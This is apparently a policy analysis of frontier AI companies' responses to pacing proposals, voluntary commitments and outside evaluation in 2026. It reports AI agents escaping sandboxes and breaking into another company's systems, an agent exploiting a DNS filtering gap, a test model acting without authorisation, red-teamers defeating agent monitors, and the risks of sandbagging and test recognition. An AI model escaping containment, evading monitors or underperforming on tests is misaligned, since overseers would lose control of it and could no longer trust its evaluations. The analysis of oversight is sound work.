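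| November | Dario Amodei | Speed limits on AI that improves AI | Legislation sets them |
| December | Dario Amodei | Considering a temporary halt | Other major countries join, and he doubts that it would last |

None of these offers involves a body that could give a company orders over its government's head. The 2023 agency would have come closer.

### Anthropic: inspection now, slowing down together

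Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more with each essay he published during the year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that Anthropic and other safety advocates had so far concentrated on measures that kept later options open, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. He now considered these insufficient. That same month, Anthropic published research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and later cited it as a reason to develop tools for pacing.

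In September Amodei went from preparing for a slowdown to calling for one, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was that in July OpenAI's agents had broken out of an internal test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better behaved, might be able to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

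He had not supported the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. He argued that the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them for longer would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models do show such behaviour, and he thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. His support for delay therefore depends on whether there is useful safety work to do in that time. That condition is reasonable, but each company would judge for itself whether it was met.

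Amodei's plan has three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order. In the first, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has committed to do unilaterally. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He noted that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

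Anthropic set no conditions on its offer to be monitored, but its offer to slow down depended mostly on what others did. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation at the end of November. The law would make developers assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over all the work of improving itself, and it would pace frontier development more generally. This was a lot for Anthropic's chief executive to ask for, because speed limits would restrict his own company's research as well as its rivals'. On the same day, Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks to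 make them safer, a step that did not depend on Congress (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Amodei still rejected a halt or pause in the November essay, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI has great benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A week later he sounded more open to a pause. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, he said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, though he questioned whether the agreement would last. He preferred a mix of national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

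The two remarks fit together if his main objection is to stopping while China carries on, but less well if he also objects to losing the benefits of AI, since an international agreement would delay those just as much. His plan for dealing with China includes keeping the export controls. A Chinese negotiator would presumably notice that these would protect the American lead whether an agreement held or failed.

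### OpenAI: common standards, then common limits

In July, OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. But by early September, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), Altman was talking to staff at a company-wide meeting about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival laboratories.

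On 23 September Sam Altman addressed the UN Security Council, at what was reportedly its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that he called any level of catastrophic risk unacceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He also said companies should not train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control. Taken literally, the first standard would rule out nearly all frontier training, because nobody can show that the risk is zero. The second is looser, and how strict it is depends largely on who decides whether a case is strong.

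Altman's practical requests were milder. He wanted common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. As Stanciuc describes them, these proposals leave the checking to countries, whereas the agency proposed in 2023 would have done its own inspections and restricted deployment. The information companies would have to share is mostly about safety, except for capability test results, which rivals would also like to see.

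In the speech, Altman also told the Council that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and promised, with no condition about rivals, that it would do so again. Two days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused its most advanced training.

After the pause, OpenAI put more weight on joint action. Its October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, recommended combining collective action by the laboratories with government measures to change their incentives and make monitoring easier. It left concrete proposals on pacing for later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed on 30 November, supplied some of those proposals. The two wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

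Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the two principles behind the statement. Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI could become relative to people, and those limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, the test would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing. Altman and Brockman argued that the rules had to be shared because more careful laboratories would otherwise fall behind.

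They proposed perplexity as the main measure of capability, as Pachocki had done a week earlier. According to Faisal, Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses what models gain from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which they work through a problem in writing before answering. Because of the second weakness, a developer could keep perplexity just within a limit and still make its model more capable by training it to reason better.

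A capability limit would also reverse the usual incentive to cheat. Companies normally want their models to score well, but a company close to the limit would want a low score, and could get one by submitting a weakened version of its model. Inspectors would need to verify that the model they tested was the one the company used. Outsiders can't check even the scores OpenAI has published, because it computed them on its own internal code.

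Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. According to Faisal, they also did not mention government involvement. A proposal with those gaps is easy to endorse because nobody knows yet what companies would have to give up. Still, it publicly commits OpenAI to the principle that capability itself should have a limit, which goes further than asking for tests or reports.

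### Google, Meta, SpaceX and Microsoft

There is less evidence on the other large American developers, and most of it concerns domestic arrangements. Google, Meta and SpaceX signed the White House accord, which also covers oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the White House that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed that the public needed to be confident that the technology worked as intended.

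According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the administration was considering giving the accord legal force, which makes the signatures harder to interpret. A company might sign because it would accept binding audits, or because a voluntary arrangement that appears to work would help it argue against binding ones. Either way, it did not agree to admit inspectors from an international body.

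Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, and Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. The essay's plan has three very different steps, and it is unclear from Musk's response which of them he would accept. Microsoft was not among the six signers of the accord, although it has a testing agreement with the US government. The accord is a single American document, so Microsoft's absence from it is no evidence that the company would refuse international oversight.

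### The staff letter

Employees have less to lose than their companies from a public call for restraint, and they know more than outsiders about what is coming. In late July, 1,134 people at frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later.

The signers' only request was that the US government back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that AI companies believed they might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

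The list is impressive more for the seniority of its signatories than for their number. They include Amodei, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. thezvi considered xAI, by then part of SpaceX, the one conspicuous absence.

A count by Andrew Trask, which thezvi reproduces, compares the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

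| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

About 96% of the staff in this count did not sign. This figure is a poor measure of opposition, because many of them work in sales or administration and some may never have seen the letter. But it does mean that the letter can't be treated as a poll of the workforce. The gap between the companies is also hard to interpret. Anthropic may employ more people who worry about fast progress, or its staff may have found it easier to sign a letter that their chief executive had signed.

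The signers also disagreed about what might come next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signer opposed stopping but welcomed coordinated pacing to give everyone time to prepare. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. He suggested that an agreement could begin with just the United States and China.

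Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, criticised the letter for playing down the danger. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity, and that readers would probably assume the former. thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and correct, because fewer people would have signed a blunter letter. He is probably right about that, but it means the signatures support only the narrow request to prepare.

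One signer, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, was unusually specific about what companies should share. He wanted them to be more open domestically about their frontier training, their internal use of models and the pace of progress, as well as about risks and safeguards. Much of this is information about capabilities. He argued that the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions about the pace of AI without the facts. He also wanted governments to build the capacity for verifiable international agreements, because openness alone would not end a race between countries.

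Surveys can reach people who would not sign a letter. In the best-known survey on AI laboratory practices, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to judge 50 statements about what leading developers should do. Of the 51 who answered, 98% at least somewhat agreed that developers should commission third-party audits of their models, and the average response to each statement was favourable. The company experts agreed more, on average, than the others.

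The survey shows strong support for outside checks among people who might have been expected to resist them. But although respondents approved of all 50 measures, they did not have to choose between them, or between any of them and a product launch. The sample was small and picked for its expertise. The survey also predates the commercial pressures of 2026, and it asked what developers should do rather than what an employer would accept.

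### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause became public on 18 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers run it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework.

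This pause was fairly short. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September and was training another model by 20 September, when another incident occurred. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an agent that was supposed to search for information found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. It used the gap to reach a public chatbot outside the sandbox. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

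On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its newest generation of models, and any internal use that let them operate tools. It abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned to start a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for software developers continued as usual.

Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI would end its pause "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition did not depend on what rivals did, unlike nearly everything else company leaders were offering, and it left the decision entirely to OpenAI. On 28 September the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't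 quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", without giving a figure. The company lost the computing time it had spent on the abandoned run and gave its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, while continuing to pay for its data centres. But it did not give up existing sales, and it may have had other uses for the computers, which would have made the loss smaller. Siddiqui reports that two weeks before the pause, demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

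A rival should learn less from the pause if OpenAI was short of computing capacity at the time. In the worked example of the two-firm race with a shared loss of 200, a firm should be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 35% likely to be careful. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose the firm's estimate starts at 30%, and 60% of careful companies and 20% of hasty ones would pause after such an incident. Seeing the pause then raises the estimate to 56%, well above the threshold. If a shortage of capacity means that 50% of hasty companies would pause, the estimate rises only to 34%, just below the threshold.

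A model that breaks into other people's systems is a legal and commercial liability, so a company that cared only about profit might also stop to repair it. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will interrupt training when its own safeguards fail in public, but weaker evidence that it would do what pacing requires, which is to hold back a well-behaved model because the industry as a whole is moving too fast.

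Amodei proposed a harder test when he wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. 北京商报 reports that over the summer Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training. But Anthropic had just found three escapes of its own in a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, so it too was responding at least partly to its own failures.

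### The charge of insincerity

Many people did not believe OpenAI's announcement of a pause. BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* cites experts who doubted that the company would give its competitors time and thought that public relations might be part of the explanation. It may be, but the pause could still be real. A company that wanted only publicity could have found a cheaper way to get it than scrapping a training run.

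In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) makes a more careful case against Anthropic. He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes and that his three steps are potentially good ideas, but objects that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the race to slow down, and Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

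Karpf also argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic. The company wants the government to require testing and auditing that it already does, which would cost its competitors more than it would cost Anthropic. This is a familiar form of regulatory capture, in which an industry or leading firm shapes the rules to suit itself. Karpf would rather see existing law enforced more strictly. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who has pointed out that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

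The argument is strong for audits and evaluators, whose costs weigh most on small companies and those that have not started. It is weaker for limits on capability. A cap restrains whoever reaches it first, which in late 2026 would probably have meant Anthropic or OpenAI, and lets everyone behind them catch up. A leader that wanted only to protect its position would do better to ask for expensive paperwork. But a limit on the *rate* of progress could keep the companies in their current order, and Amodei's plan includes such limits. Most of the details needed to determine whether pacing helps the leader are still missing.

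Before Karpf wrote, Amodei had acknowledged in his September essay that people accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture because of its warnings and its support for regulation. He replied that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit". In November he wrote that it had at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Altman answered the worry about capture by telling the Security Council that standards should not lock in the existing leaders and should support developers of both open and closed models.

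Amodei's other answer is that a reputation for safety is good for business. He calls this a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, companies have a commercial reason to adopt safeguards even without a regulator.

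The same mechanism makes their statements harder to trust, because a company that gains staff and customers by sounding responsible has a reason to do so whatever it intends. It may also have a reason to keep its word, since recruits who joined because of a promise can leave if the company breaks it. That reason is stronger if outsiders can see when a promise is broken. Karpf predicts that Anthropic will revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Several developers promised outside checks well before 2026, and some of those promises have already become inconvenient.

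## How companies have kept voluntary promises of outside checks

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them (red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Other promises ranged from labelling AI-generated pictures to supporting research on cancer and climate change. The companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises, and the White House set up no way to check whether they kept them.

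Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from public documents whether companies had kept their commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company got a point only if, by the end of 2024, it had published evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

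The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did much better at joining forums than at showing that they had shared anything:

| Information-sharing indicator | Companies that scored, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
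| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |

Every company got the first point because it belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Wang and colleagues gave no further credit for membership because they found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through the consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on the last line, because they had signed agreements letting the institute test their models directly. By contrast, all 16 companies had reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, which is plausible because a list of a product's abilities also advertises it.

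The other 14 companies did not necessarily refuse to share anything with the government. Some of them, such as Palantir and Salesforce, are not frontier developers, and officials may never have asked them for anything. The lack of evidence matters more for Google, Microsoft and Meta, which were all training large models at the time.

### What public documents miss

Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing anything and still score badly. This matters most for security, because a company with a good programme for catching spies among its staff has sensible reasons not to describe it. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

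The scores can also be too generous, because a company can publish a policy and ignore it. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other actions undercut those steps. For example, Meta got its point on child protection for partnering with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

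The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signers averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the companies that signed first had the least to change, and their record is a poor guide to how they would respond to a rule that required something new.

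### Seoul and the safety frameworks

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, which was an easier promise to check. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below the thresholds it had set. A few more companies signed later.

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, which left at least four signers without one. The twelve included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. It missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished version and published one in August.

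*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is high, as the older industries have had decades to develop their methods.

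It is more useful to compare companies with what AI companies have already promised. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. Combining the best governance practices would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Fear of helping competitors can't explain much of this, because appointing a risk officer or giving auditors a role reveals nothing about how a company's models work.

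Stelling and colleagues also found it hard to say what would count as breaking these promises. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and they often don't make clear who makes the final decision. The assessment, like the scoring of the White House commitments, covers what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague document would score poorly.

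Several companies also judge their own risks relative to those their competitors create. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it first announced publicly that it was doing so. Anthropic had promised to hold back models whose safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with a weaker one that depends partly on whether it is ahead of its competitors.

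Such clauses are defensible because if a careless rival has already released a dangerous system, a careful company may reduce the total risk very little by holding back its own. But Stelling and colleagues point out that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards together, as each company's lapse gives the next a reason to relax. In terms of the two-firm race, these companies have written that they will be careful only while their rivals are. This is some of the best evidence that competition weakens voluntary promises, and it also suggests that the same companies could keep a stricter promise if something held their rivals to it.

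Stelling and colleagues found that other commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Because companies don't always publish a log explaining their changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a commitment because it had learned something or because it was no longer willing to keep it.

Some of these documents now have legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must submit their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office. California's maximum fine equals only about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The threat of a fine may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since a promise to "consider" something is hard to violate.

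### The accord of September 2026

President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord has four commitments. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that it has no penalties. Trump has called it "morally binding".

In early December the companies agreed dates with the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan lists what each company has undertaken to do:

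| By the end of | Undertaking |
| --- | --- |
| December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Have an outside auditor under contract |
| December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for these controls |
| January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

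Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies making them, and open to public verification. The accord improves on the first two counts. It sets dates, and it covers six companies that build AI models or the chips for them, whereas the 2023 list mixed frontier developers with sellers of office software. It does much less for public verification. A company could meet all five deadlines while publishing only its plan for technical controls, and it could choose an auditor that spends a week reading its policies over one that spends months inside the company.

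The government has other ways to pressure the companies. In October the task force's leaders warned companies not to report problems late, do too little to correct them or avoid responsibility. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and that one of the task force's vice chairs is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, but the meeting began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline in the table.

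A company that missed its deadlines would therefore miss them just as officials were deciding whether voluntary promises were enough. The same government put export controls on two Anthropic models in June, so the companies know that it can act quickly. If all six comply by the end of January, that will be good evidence that they respond to a government with power over them, but weaker evidence of what they would do for an international body without such power.

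### Testing by the US government

Wang and colleagues found two testing agreements. There are now five, under CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. These agreements give outsiders some of the most direct access of any promises in this record, because government staff can examine a model themselves without relying on the company's account of it.

They are also agreements with the companies' home government, which buys AI systems and controls exports. A foreign institute has less to offer companies or threaten them with. Anthropic had worked with Britain's AI Security Institute before, but in September 2026 it declined to submit its latest model to the institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

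Testing a model shortly before its release also misses some of the worst dangers. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that such testing could not have caught problems like those behind July's break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Companies use their models internally long before selling them, and a misaligned model could do harm during that time, for example by tampering with its successor's training. The danger also depends on how the company runs the model, including whether its monitoring covers every copy in use. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

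Apollo Research's business is testing models, and it is moving towards embedded evaluation itself, so it has a stake in this conclusion. But the Hugging Face case supports the conclusion, because the agents escaped during an internal test, and a government team that waited for the finished product would have arrived too late.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators who would verify that a company was following its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the company's finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

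Anthropic began to put this into practice on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit that had already reviewed several of its risk reports. The team's six members use company equipment, work in Anthropic's offices and have access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

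#### What they may see and publish

Anthropic says it wants the evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It acknowledges that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help criminals and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to see this information and publish what evidence they can, along with reasoned conclusions.

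Brundage and colleagues recommended much the same division of labour in *Frontier AI Auditing*. METR's work at Anthropic seems to have moved beyond the lowest of their four assurance levels, because METR received a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive internal data for its autumn assessment. It is still far from the highest level, because six people with staff passes can look for contradictions but would have trouble proving that nobody had hidden anything from them.

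According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. It can require METR to remove non-public information, and the amount it removes has varied greatly. In March 2026, METR (2026) counted only five redactions in Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic made four of them to protect intellectual property. METR thought publishing the five passages would have done the company some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

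The redactions were much heavier in November, when the subject changed from whether a model might work against Anthropic to how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. An honest answer to the second question describes how the company gets ahead of its competitors. As AI does more of the work of building AI, more safety questions will have answers that reveal competitive information, so Anthropic could conceal more each year under the same redaction rights even if it becomes no more secretive.

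METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic in print, which is uncomfortable for a company preparing to sell shares. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR wrote in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". After Anthropic issued another report in August, METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

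#### Who pays them

METR is funded mostly by donors. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies it assesses give it large amounts of free model use. A small part of its income comes from technical work for the European AI Office, and Britain's AI Security Institute is among its supporters. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*, so it could probably survive a dispute with any one company.

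This arrangement will be hard to copy across a whole industry. The six signers of the accord must each find an auditor by the end of December, and most auditors charge the companies they audit. An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to keep that company as a client. A levy on all frontier developers, paid into a common fund that assigned the auditors, would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit without relying on philanthropy.

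#### Who can dismiss them

Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and can presumably ask it to leave. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, raises this as one of several objections to Amodei's comparison with banking. A bank can't expel its supervisor, who works for the government, whereas METR's staff know that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Gyges also doubts that METR is independent or large enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges considers METR's free use of the models a form of payment, and traces some of its funding to a philanthropic organisation whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. METR had only about 35 employees at the time to review a company with thousands.

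Gyges raised these objections in mid-September, before METR's team had moved in, and some have held up better than others. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic, so it is hard to believe that it is too friendly to do so. The complaint about size is stronger, since six evaluators is roughly one for every 900 Anthropic employees. Anthropic's ability to dismiss METR also remains a weakness. METR could make a dismissal public, which would hurt Anthropic's reputation. That would deter Anthropic from dismissing METR on a whim, but perhaps not if METR were about to publish something that would prevent a product launch.

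The other developers have given outsiders more limited access. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had spent three weeks doing the same at Anthropic in March and had also found vulnerabilities. Both companies let METR publish that their defences had vulnerabilities, which suggests that they will accept some embarrassment in exchange for finding them.

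#### Keeping secrets, and judging without them

A company that lets outsiders in has to trust them not to leak its secrets. In *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR describes six levels of confidentiality. For the most sensitive material, such as the abilities of an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved may know which company they are working with, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions are necessary. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either incident. An international inspectorate holding the secrets of every frontier developer would be a far more attractive target.

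Secrecy also makes the evaluators' conclusions less useful. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Financial auditors can apply shared accounting rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. When a company reports good results on tests of its model's behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the model to pass those tests.

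If that is right, other researchers need to see the evidence so that they can argue about it and develop better methods. Letting auditors see the details and publish only their conclusions works best when everyone agrees on how to draw conclusions from those details. METR and Anthropic both reported significant uncertainty about how to interpret much of the evidence that Anthropic removed in November. Outside experts, who can't see that evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

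### Would an international inspector get the same access?

Anthropic chose METR after working with it for a year, and it keeps the power to remove text from METR's reports and probably to end the arrangement. Anthropic might not know an international inspector, could not dismiss the inspector or remove text from the inspector's reports, and might suspect that what the inspector learned would reach a foreign government or competitor. METR's access is therefore good evidence that outsiders can work inside a frontier developer without stopping its work, but much weaker evidence that the company would give the same access to someone it had not chosen.

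An international inspector might be easier to accept in one respect, though. Anthropic now bears the expense and embarrassment of admitting evaluators, while its rivals decide how much outside evaluation to allow. An inspectorate that visited every frontier developer on the same terms would expose them all equally and tell Anthropic whether the others were being careful. A company that accepts one-sided inspection may well prefer inspection that also covers its rivals, provided that it trusts the inspectors with its secrets.

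In November the House of Commons committee that covers business and technology asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment of AI research and development at the company. METR had concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic broadly agreed with these conclusions but refused to hand over the evidence. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive, but conceded that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

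Unlike a technical inspectorate, a committee of politicians has no laboratory and no equivalent of METR's codenames, and it usually publishes what it learns. Anthropic could reasonably refuse it and still admit trained inspectors who had signed confidentiality agreements. But the refusal shows that a company that has shown evidence to one outsider may still withhold it from a public authority, even in a country whose government the company describes as a valued partner.

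The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material and narrowed the request to a confidential copy by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, its main worry was probably publication, which an international inspectorate could address with strict secrecy rules. If it refuses again, such rules may not be enough, and the company may want a say in who the inspectors are.

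## How companies have responded to the European Union and foreign testing institutes

The European Commission has several ways to make an American company hand over evidence, whereas a committee of the British Parliament has few. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer for withholding information, wherever the developer has its headquarters. The EU's experience is therefore the nearest thing to a trial of supranational oversight, although a short one. The main duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them on general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude) until 2 August 2026.

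### Duties and powers

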